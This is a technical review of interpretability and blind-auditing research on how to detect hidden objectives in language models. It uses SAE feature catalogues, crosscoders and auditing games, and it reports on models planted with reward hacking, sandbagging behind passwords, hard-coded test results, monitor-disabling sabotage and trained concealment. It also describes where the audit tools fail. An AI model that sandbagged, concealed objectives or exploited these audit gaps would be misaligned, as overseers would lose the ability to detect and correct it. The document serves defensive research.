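The residual dictionary preserved performance on general text, but it explained the specialised text no better than the directly added features did, and a fully retrained SAE explained far more. An auditor who only wants to analyse a few hundred transcripts has little need to preserve performance on general text. But the residual features for the UN debates resembled the existing features less than the directly added ones did, so subtraction may help keep familiar features out of the top of a ranking, although Koriagin and colleagues didn't test rankings.

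They also warn that residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 50 million tokens have poorly defined features. Wu and Che's Lunaria dictionary had 17,056 positions for 4,096 features, or about four per feature. With so little text, a feature may fit the wording of a few answers. Wu and Che don't mention ranking the features on held-out transcripts.

Dictionary size also favours the atlas method. Wu and Che matched the SAE to the residual dictionary, with 4,096 features and 16 active at each position. But the atlas method also uses the atlas's 65,536 features, probably with 100 or more active at a time, to describe ordinary activity. The SAE must describe all of Mistral's activity with 4,096 features, only as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers normally make SAEs much larger.

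The crosscoder has a further disadvantage because Wu and Che paired the altered Mistral with Llama, which mixed the effects of the planted objective with every other difference between the two models. If they had paired it with ordinary Mistral, almost all the differences would have come from LoRA.

### The missing control

Researchers would need to change the atlas and the transcripts one at a time to separate their effects. The table shows the combinations that Wu and Che tested for Mistral, with the rank of the first related feature in each.

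| Training text for the dictionary | Atlas subtracted | Atlas not subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and control transcripts | 1 | Not reported |
| 400 million tokens | Not reported | 12 |

The most important gap is in the upper right. To fill it, Wu and Che could train an ordinary SAE on the same 17,056 positions, with the same 4,096 features and 16 active, using Mistral's full activations instead of the residuals. If the planted objective still ranked first, the transcripts would be enough to explain its rank, and the atlas would have added nothing to it. If it fell to around twelfth, the subtraction would explain why it ranked first in the residual dictionary. The experiment would take little compute, since the activations have to be computed for the residual dictionary anyway. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that such an SAE would represent the objective well, but they don't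 show how many features for common words or chat formatting would rank above it.

Researchers can already separate these two effects with the stage-wise method from the Transformer Circuits Thread. They train the original model's SAE further on either the new text or the fine-tuned model, so they can tell which features changed because of the text and which because of the model.

Another control would test whether the top feature represents an aim to promote Lunaria Mousse or only the brand's name. The panel models have never encountered the brand, so the atlas probably has no entry for it, and the name could end up in the residual of any model that reads it. Wu and Che could run ordinary Mistral on the altered model's transcripts and train a residual dictionary on the result. If a Lunaria feature ranked first there too, it would represent the name. Kassem and colleagues make a similar comparison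 during training by running both models on the same answers.

They also applied their method to two identical copies of Llama. When two models use a feature equally, each model's decoder direction accounts for half of the combined length. This share was between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the features in question, so the method correctly found no difference between the copies. Wu and Che's ranking can't produce a null result like this by itself, because some feature will always rank first, even in a model with no planted objective.

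## What have feature comparisons revealed in real models?

Unless researchers have planted an objective in a model, they don't know in advance what a comparison should find, so they need evidence that a suspicious feature affects the model's answers and that other models lack it. The comparisons published so far offer fairly convincing evidence that features affect answers, but much less convincing evidence that other models lack them.

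### Political answers in Qwen

Wu and Che searched for political features in ordinary Mistral and Qwen. For each model, they compared 96 transcripts on political topics with 96 neutral ones about institutions, and ranked the features the same way as in the planted tests. The top-ranked features in both atlases covered much the same subjects: public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections.

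The residual dictionaries differed more. Qwen's contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, stories of election irregularities, and law-and-order arguments that give little weight to individual rights. Mistral's top features concerned refusing protest permits in the name of public order, surveillance and terrorism, and sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Both residual dictionaries therefore had a public-order theme, but Wu and Che tested only Qwen's cluster further.

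As with the planted objectives, they then suppressed the combined direction of the top six residual features while Qwen wrote its answers. They measured how often Qwen declined to engage with politically sensitive questions and how often it discussed social issues in terms of law and order instead of individual rights. Each measure covered 1,000 answers, 50 for each of 20 prompts. The strongest suppression reduced refusals from 100% to 64% and law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 requests about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

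This is good evidence that the direction affects Qwen's political answers, but not that it represents a slant. Wu and Che chose the features for being more active on political text, so the direction may partly represent politics in general. Removing it could therefore make Qwen fail to follow political questions without affecting its recipes. A better control would use political questions that Qwen normally answers without refusing or appealing to public order, but Wu and Che found none in the topics they tested. Both measures also start at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower them.

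The figures are also less precise than they would be with 1,000 independent answers, because the answers come from only 20 prompts. If Qwen always refused 13 of the prompts after suppression and never refused the other seven, the refusal rate would be 65%, but another set of prompts might give a quite different rate. The 95% margin of error around 64% would be about 21 percentage points if each prompt always got the same response, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 independent answers.

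An automatic rubric scored the answers, with no human ratings for comparison. An answer that mentioned neither public order nor individual rights would presumably lower the framing share too. Wu and Che withhold the prompts and transcripts because others could use them to elicit the same content, publication could endanger collaborators with ties to certain countries, and quotations might circulate out of context. Researchers can request the material, but ordinary readers can't check whether the prompts were about riots or emergencies, topics that would make talk of public order unsurprising.

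Wu and Che also don't report how the four panel models answer the same prompts. Comparing those answers would be the simplest way to find out whether Qwen is unusual. Qwen's residual can't show this, because part of it comes from Qwen's absence from the panel. Another check would be to look in Atlas A, whose panel includes Qwen, for an entry with this content. If the framing is a distinct trait of Qwen, that entry might have strong support in Qwen and weak support in the other models.

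### Why shared features can look exclusive

A crosscoder trained on two models seems to offer a more direct answer, because an auditor can compare the lengths of a feature's two decoder directions. But the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which Wu and Che avoid, can make this comparison misleading. For each active feature, it is

penalty = λ z (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here z is the feature's strength, d_A and d_B are its directions in models A and B, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues described the problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). This problem can arise from the formula in two ways.

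One cause of falsely exclusive features is shrinkage, in which the crosscoder's sparsity penalty reduces the contributions it reconstructs. Suppose a concept contributes 4 units to model A's activation and 0.4 to model B's, and let u be the reconstructed contribution. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, training minimises (4 − u)² + u for model A, which gives u = 3.5. For model B it minimises (0.4 − u)² + u, which gives u = 0 because u can't be negative. Model B's direction disappears, so the concept looks exclusive to A although B represents it too.

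The other is splitting, where training learns a concept shared by both models as two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept contributes 3 units to each model. A single shared feature adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the loss, and so do two separate features. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so their total loss is the same. If training produces the split version, an auditor finds two features that each look exclusive to one model.

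BatchTopK reduces both problems. It does not penalise the lengths of the directions, which removes the pressure to shrink weak ones to zero. It also limits how many features can be active, and splitting a concept uses two of those places where a shared feature would use one. However, Kassem and colleagues argue that this fixed limit also favours shared features over real differences.

### Reserving features for each model

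Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to correct this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). They divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, the loss is

L = ‖x_A − D_A z_A − S_A z_S‖² + ‖x_B − D_B z_B − S_B z_S‖²

where x_A and x_B are the two activations, z_A and z_B the strengths of the reserved features, and z_S the strengths of the shared ones. D_A and D_B hold the directions of the reserved features, and S_A and S_B hold the shared features' directions in each model. Since z_A doesn't occur in model B's half of the loss, errors in reconstructing B can't pull A's features towards something that both models use.

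Their main comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a newer model than the one Wu and Che audited. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model. A feature reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features weighted most towards Llama had an average of 11% of their combined direction length in Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a space of 256 numbers, and gave each of two imaginary models about 51 concepts of its own. Both models shared the remaining concepts, but a random transformation changed their directions in the second model. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is likely with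 real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which are reserved features that represent a shared concept or nothing recognisable.

The design produces some false positives because training fills the reserved places even when the model has too few exclusive concepts. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts and 100 reserved places, at least 49 places must hold duplicates or concepts that aren't exclusive. With real models, nobody knows how many places to reserve.

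Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because an auditor can discard a false alarm but can't examine a feature that the method missed. The argument is reasonable if discarding false alarms takes little effort. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 of the reserved features were active and had labels that passed a detection test. Claude Opus 4.1 then flagged 602 of them as worth attention. Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content.

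Llama and Qwen each had reserved features for many of these topics, including hacking instructions, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to get round a model's safety training. A concept can't be exclusive to both models, so dividing the dictionary seems to have caused the splitting problem again. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may implement the same safety behaviour in different ways.

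### Does the other model lack the feature?

To measure how exclusive a feature is, Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether its effect carries over to the other model. They fit a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and translate the feature's direction through it. Then they steer one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, using open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and

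exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The DFC's reserved features received the top score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features. But a feature can score 5 either because the other model has no counterpart or because the map failed to find it. For example, steering Llama with its feature for floating islands made it describe a resort on a floating island. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases about "the user", so the feature scored 5. Yet Qwen very likely has some way to represent islands. Other features with the top score concern hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django.

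Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a representation is exclusive to one model, not that the concept behind it is. A score of 5 means that this particular direction didn't carry over to the other model through a linear map. An auditor still has to compare the models' answers to learn whether they behave differently.

The shared part of the dictionary passed a more demanding test. The researchers started with a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features most similar to it in Llama, then averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user much as Llama had. The closest single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the original direction, so an auditor looking for one entry called "sycophancy" might have found nothing.

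### Political slants and a copyright refusal

The table shows the political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken examined most closely. They trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, and the third column shows how many of the five contained each feature.

| Feature | Model | Runs, out of 5 | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen | 5 | Strongly pro-government answers | Franker answers on banned topics |
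| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| China's lending abroad | Qwen | 3 | Unprompted pro-government text | No clear effect |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | 2 | Unprompted pro-government text | No clear effect |
| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | 2 | Unprompted pro-government text | No clear effect |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same two researchers, calls the findings "reasonably consistent", but the five runs were not exact repeats. Three reserved 5% of the features for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 3% and 1%. The count also depends on what the researchers accepted as a match. For example, both Llama features listed for the 3% run concern American political rhetoric more broadly, and the word "exceptionalism" is not in either label.

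Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the party-alignment and exceptionalism features at various strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Even when the prompts were about other countries, the steered models brought up China or the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

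The evidence that the feature affects the model's ordinary behavior is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and suppressing its feature produces a more truthful answer, so the feature contributes to Qwen's normal behavior. Llama normally gives a balanced answer about the United States, and suppressing its feature has no noticeable effect. Amplifying the feature shows that Llama can produce nationalist text, but not that its ordinary answers lean that way. The rating scale for China also combines refusals with opinions, since a smooth refusal scores 3 out of 5. A lower score could therefore mean that Qwen refuses less often, even if the views it expresses haven't changed.

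A second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training the base version of Qwen3 8B. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for party alignment. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the feature may be a Qwen trait that survived DeepSeek's training, so the result doesn't show that two developers produced it independently.

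GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the feature made the model try to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it invented most of them. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political censorship, but they had not expected this difference. This finding is the best evidence in their study that a comparison can draw attention to something new. Asking both models for song lyrics would also have revealed the difference, but someone would have had to think of that test.

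### Who counts as normal?

Both studies found something political in a Qwen model, but only Jiralerspong and Bricken's design could also detect a slant in the model Qwen was compared with. All four models on Wu and Che's panel for Qwen came from Western developers, so a tendency the four share can become an ordinary atlas feature, while a tendency of Qwen's is more likely to look like an anomaly.

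Suppose four models answer a question about a banned protest by discussing individual rights, and a fifth discusses public order. An atlas built on a panel of the first four will tend to pick out the fifth as unusual. If the panel instead consisted of four models that discuss public order, the rights-based answer would seem unusual, although no model had changed. The panel determines what counts as normal, so a report of unusual features is incomplete without a description of the panel.

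Wu and Che acknowledge that the framing might not stand out against a panel that included models closer to Qwen, and they want every audit report to name its panel. They also ask readers not to treat the finding as a judgement of Qwen's values. However, their measures also contain a norm, because they counted answers that put public order before individual rights but not answers that ignored public order.

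A comparison of two models treats both alike, but it shows only how they differ from each other. A feature that Llama has and Qwen lacks may be common to every American model, and any slant the two share won't appear as a difference. The screening adds another standard, because Jiralerspong and Bricken's instructions to Claude list censorship among the things to flag but don't mention nationalism. Claude therefore had clearer guidance for finding a Chinese slant than an American one.

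A mixed panel with several models each from China, Europe and the United States would help more than either design, because it could show whether a framing is typical of a whole region. For some audits, a one-sided panel is appropriate. Wu and Che suggest building one from models that have already passed safety checks. That panel would be a deliberate standard, and features absent from it would be a reason for closer review, not proof of danger.

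### One model before and after training

A model's own earlier version can also serve as the standard for comparison. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

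To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and the retrained model on 44 prompts and calculated each feature's change in average activity:

change = average activity after training − average activity before training

They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased the most, then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features from the retrained models reduced their misalignment.

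The most effective feature represents what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. In the texts they used to interpret it, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats on prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned these characters from its original training text. Taking on such a character makes it easier for the model to produce bad advice about cars, so training on that advice strengthens the character. The character then influences answers on other subjects.

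This is the strongest causal evidence from any of these comparisons, and it came from an SAE that the researchers didn't retrain for each new version of the model. The SAE worked like an atlas for one family of models because the extra training was short and left most of the model's representations unchanged. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training might require a crosscoder. They also knew what behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out.

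Ranking features by how much they increased leaves out those that training weakened. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI searched for these in the same models. The feature that had weakened most is active on instructional text and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the weakened features did little to misalign the original model when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI concludes that the weakened features protect against misalignment, while the toxic and sarcastic features cause it.

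A language model labeled this feature "instructional explanatory content", which gives no hint of its importance for safety. An auditor who selected features by their labels would probably have passed over it. In another follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) start from the bad answers and use attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output.

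In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), working outside OpenAI, found the same pattern in four models that anyone can download. After harmful training, features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters grew stronger, and features for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text related to the causal features. They found recurring stories of villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters come from human writing. Jiralerspong and Bricken have no comparable evidence about the origin of their political features, which may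 come from deliberate training or from the data.

### Checking a model before release

Wang and colleagues propose monitoring features during training as an early warning of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and measured how active the toxic persona feature was for each mixture. It became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared in the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

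The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. This suggests the feature can reveal problems other than the one that led researchers to it. To use it as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how often its activation rises during harmless training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it separated all the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but a real training run is longer and more varied.

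Finding the relevant features may not require prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activation increased on the training examples alone, the toxic feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. They needed the misalignment prompts only to test what the features caused.

Anthropic has used model diffing on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, describes using the method to track evaluation awareness over the course of training. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. If this grows during training, better test results may mean that the model has become safer or only that it has become better at spotting tests. Comparing features can reveal the growth but can't distinguish these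 explanations. To help distinguish them, a developer could suppress the relevant features and repeat the tests. If the model then behaved worse, and suppressing random directions of the same size had no such effect, its good results probably depended partly on recognising the test.

Anthropic suggests that a tool like the DFC might also have caught the sycophancy introduced by GPT-4o's April 2025 update. No one has tested this, and the researchers had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models when the summary appeared in March 2026. The example is also awkward for the DFC because Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments that it can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. For a routine update, applying a single dictionary to both versions, as OpenAI did, may work better.

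## Do feature catalogues help auditors who do not know what is hidden?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who knew what they were looking for. Wu and Che wrote prompts to bring out objectives they had planted themselves, and OpenAI's researchers already had questions that made their models misbehave. The auditor of a new model doesn't have this knowledge and must decide which of many thousands of features deserve attention, even though the model may be hiding nothing.

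Researchers simulate this situation with a blind audit, or auditing game. One team trains a behaviour into a model and often trains the model to deny it. A person, team or AI agent that doesn't know the behaviour then investigates with a fixed set of tools and limited time, and the organisers compare the answer with the truth. Some games also include harmless models, so that an auditor who suspects every model will raise false alarms.

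An auditor using a feature catalogue can miss a hidden behaviour because the catalogue has no feature for it, or because the feature is inactive on the text the auditor examines. Even when the catalogue shows the right feature, the auditor may overlook, misread or distrust it. A better dictionary helps only when the feature is missing, so it matters which failure occurred in each test.

### The reward-hacking game

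Later tests build on a game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which four human teams looked for an objective planted in a model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing what the developers want. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

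That result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't show how much SAE features contributed. Wu and Che describe the tools in audits of this kind as behavioural tests, data analysis and SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues credit this game with the idea of planting a behaviour by training on documents that describe it. A team that searches the training data may therefore find the behaviour described there and use the features only to confirm it. To measure what the features add, the organisers would need teams with the catalogue but no training data, and four teams are too few for a reliable comparison.

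Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents, which can play it many times. According to an unofficial summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, the investigating agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many investigations. In reading-group notes on the same work, Boyer (2025) adds that success seemed to require either the interpretability tool or semantic search, which finds text by its meaning. If this second-hand account is right, features were one way to find the objective, and semantic search was another.

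Agents can also find many planted behaviours without looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. This agent found seven of ten behaviours the researchers had planted in test models.

### Ways to search a catalogue

Searching a catalogue's labels is quick, but the auditor must already have a suspicion about what is hidden. An auditor who suspects flattery can look up "flattery" and test the features that come up. Label search doesn't help when the hidden subject is something nobody would think to look up, such as a fictional mousse.

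Auditors need a less specific suspicion if they rank features by how much their activity differs between two sets of text, as Wu and Che did. A blind auditor can't write prompts to bring out an unknown objective, but can compare feature activity on test questions with activity on ordinary chat, or on evasive answers with frank ones.

The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studied the model from the reward-hacking game, of which Anthropic has released an open-source replication. It compared answers that concealed the objective with answers that confessed it. The 43 features that distinguished them reflected both patterns that the training had created and ordinary language patterns that it had strengthened. A catalogue can therefore contain traces of concealment. But the comparison relied on already knowing which answers were concealing something, covered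 only one layer and didn't test whether the features cause the concealment.

The auditor can also start from one suspicious answer and list the features that are active on it. The strongest ones are often useless because they are active on almost any text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore rank features by a score that favours rare ones:

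score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / activation density)

Suppose a feature for commas has an average activation of 6 on the answer and is active on half of all tokens, while a feature for women has an average activation of 2 and is active on one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the comma feature scores 6 × 0.69 = 4.2 and the feature for women scores 2 × 6.9 = 13.8, so the feature for women ranks first despite its weaker activation.

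### Finding a secret the model won't tell

Cywiński and colleagues tested this search on models with three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third gave advice suited to a woman or to a man while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that received one exchange and the output of one tool. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, so it was only partly blind, and in the gender test it only had to choose between two answers.

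The study used existing SAEs for the original models, so it also tested reusing a catalogue on altered versions. On everyday questions, the features raised the auditor's success in most settings. Features from the original model, which had no secret, gave no improvement and sometimes made the auditor do worse. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the useful information came from the secret itself, and irrelevant features can mislead an auditor.

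When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, hardly any method worked. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse the request without using the secret, in which case the feature may be in the catalogue but not active. An auditor may therefore learn more by giving the model tasks that depend on the hidden knowledge than by asking about it.

Lists of related tokens helped the auditor more than written feature descriptions. Descriptions tend to be broader than a single word like "gold", and their usefulness depended heavily on their quality.

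Prefilling, a simpler method, did better than any of the features. The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Methods of this kind revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, even in response to direct questions.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that tests with planted secrets can exaggerate how well internal tools work. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on small, specialised data sets. The secret then showed up so strongly in the activations that the internal tools worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

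### AuditBench: fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is faking solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour, from example conversations or from documents describing it, with two ways of training the model not to confess, one milder and one stronger.

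The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the target and has one extra tool at a time. After investigating, it makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each model. None of the tools gives access to the training data.

The table shows the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for some of these tools. The three most successful tools use a helper model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

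| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool brought little benefit for any of the four types of model, but it did help with one model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The catalogue showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. But prefilling and raw text continuation, both with a helper model, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. This model was also one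 of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on unfamiliar models.

For the model that hard-codes test results, the features were relevant, but the agent failed to use them. One was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check whether the model was faking its solutions. The label named only a subject, so the agent still had to guess what the model does wrong there. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces good evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion.

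Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this. The SAE tool always ran the same 50 general prompts, such as "What is your goal?", so features for this behaviour may never have activated. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, because the invented users claimed to be from Anthropic.

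These results are better evidence about the SAE tool than about feature catalogues in general. The tool used a labelled catalogue that the company Goodfire had made for the original Llama. At each token it took the 50 strongest features, removed those about grammar and other low-level patterns, and then discarded tokens whose remaining features had no common theme. The agent couldn't choose the prompts or look up features on an answer it found suspicious. It also couldn't compare the feature values with those of the original model, as OpenAI had done successfully. The filter for common themes might also discard a token where one revealing feature is active among unrelated ones. A less restricted tool might do better, although it would also give the agent more ways to waste time.

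### What false leads cost

An extra tool can distract the agent from what it would have found anyway. With chat alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it could also read summaries of automated test conversations, it succeeded in only 37. In runs where it read them, it put about a third as many questions to the target as usual, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as a desire for self-preservation.

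Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Neither tool is a feature catalogue, but a list of suspicious labels could divert an agent in the same way. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the five tools that use internals made the agent worse by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

AuditBench doesn't measure the harm of reporting a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten.

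### Five models, some of them harmless

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, did include harmless models. It tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar did badly on many tests, and Oak on only one, a set of hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

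A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and no more than 50% to each harmless model, with understandable evidence for each accusation. The table shows the team's final estimates for each phase.

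| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the winning conditions, but its accusations were still mostly wrong.

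The team's deception probes, trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, provided better evidence about Cedar. They had found the problem, giving Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, so the team wasn't sure the probes were detecting deception and didn't rely on them.

No one used SAEs during the game, because training them for every model would have taken too much time and effort. After learning the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's catalogue to Cedar and Oak, two altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features were less prominent in the original Llama. One labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was relatively more active when Cedar was taking tests than in ordinary chat. So the catalogue may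 well have contained something relevant.

It is much less clear that the blue team would have found it. The feature for incorrect information was not among Cedar's most active ones. It stood out only after the researchers corrected for its unusually low activity in Cedar's ordinary chats, and its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging. The researchers also compared Cedar with its unlocked version and the original Llama, which the blue team wasn't allowed to do. The rules also forbade the team to work out which original models the red team had started from, which an auditor needs to know to choose a ready-made catalogue.

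The original Llama also produced a false lead. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled as explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, but the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor who saw this feature in an unfamiliar model could easily take it as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

### Newer blind tests

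In an auditing game that Anthropic published in January 2026, a human auditor succeeded with behavioural tests alone. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor when asked to repair it, and mixed them with two harmless models. The auditor used about 2,100 automated test conversations per audit and classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was easier than finding Cedar because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

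Even so, the automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tests had flagged the other two in individual conversations, but those conversations barely changed an average over thousands. The auditor found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Ranking features by average activity would have the same weakness, so auditors who do this should also look at the individual answers on which each feature is most active.

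Work from the second half of 2026 continues to use auditing games but offers no clear new evidence that feature catalogues help auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), from August, measures an interpretability tool by how much better an agent with the tool predicts than an agent without it. It warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the test model, and that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), from October, a blind auditor receives only a model's answers to a set of questions. The auditor must name the single most likely hidden behaviour or say that there is none, which is stricter than AuditBench, where auditors get ten guesses.

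### No blind test of a shared atlas

No published blind test appears to use an atlas shared across several models. Each SAE catalogue in the tests above was made for one model and applied to altered versions of it. Wu and Che's planted test used a shared atlas but wasn't blind.

A shared atlas might have helped the blue team in the sandbagging game by removing the need to train a full dictionary for every suspect model, the work that kept the team from using SAEs. The team could also have compared each suspect's features with those of its one trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is on both of Wu and Che's panels. It is not known whether Wu and Che's method works on the much larger models in the game.

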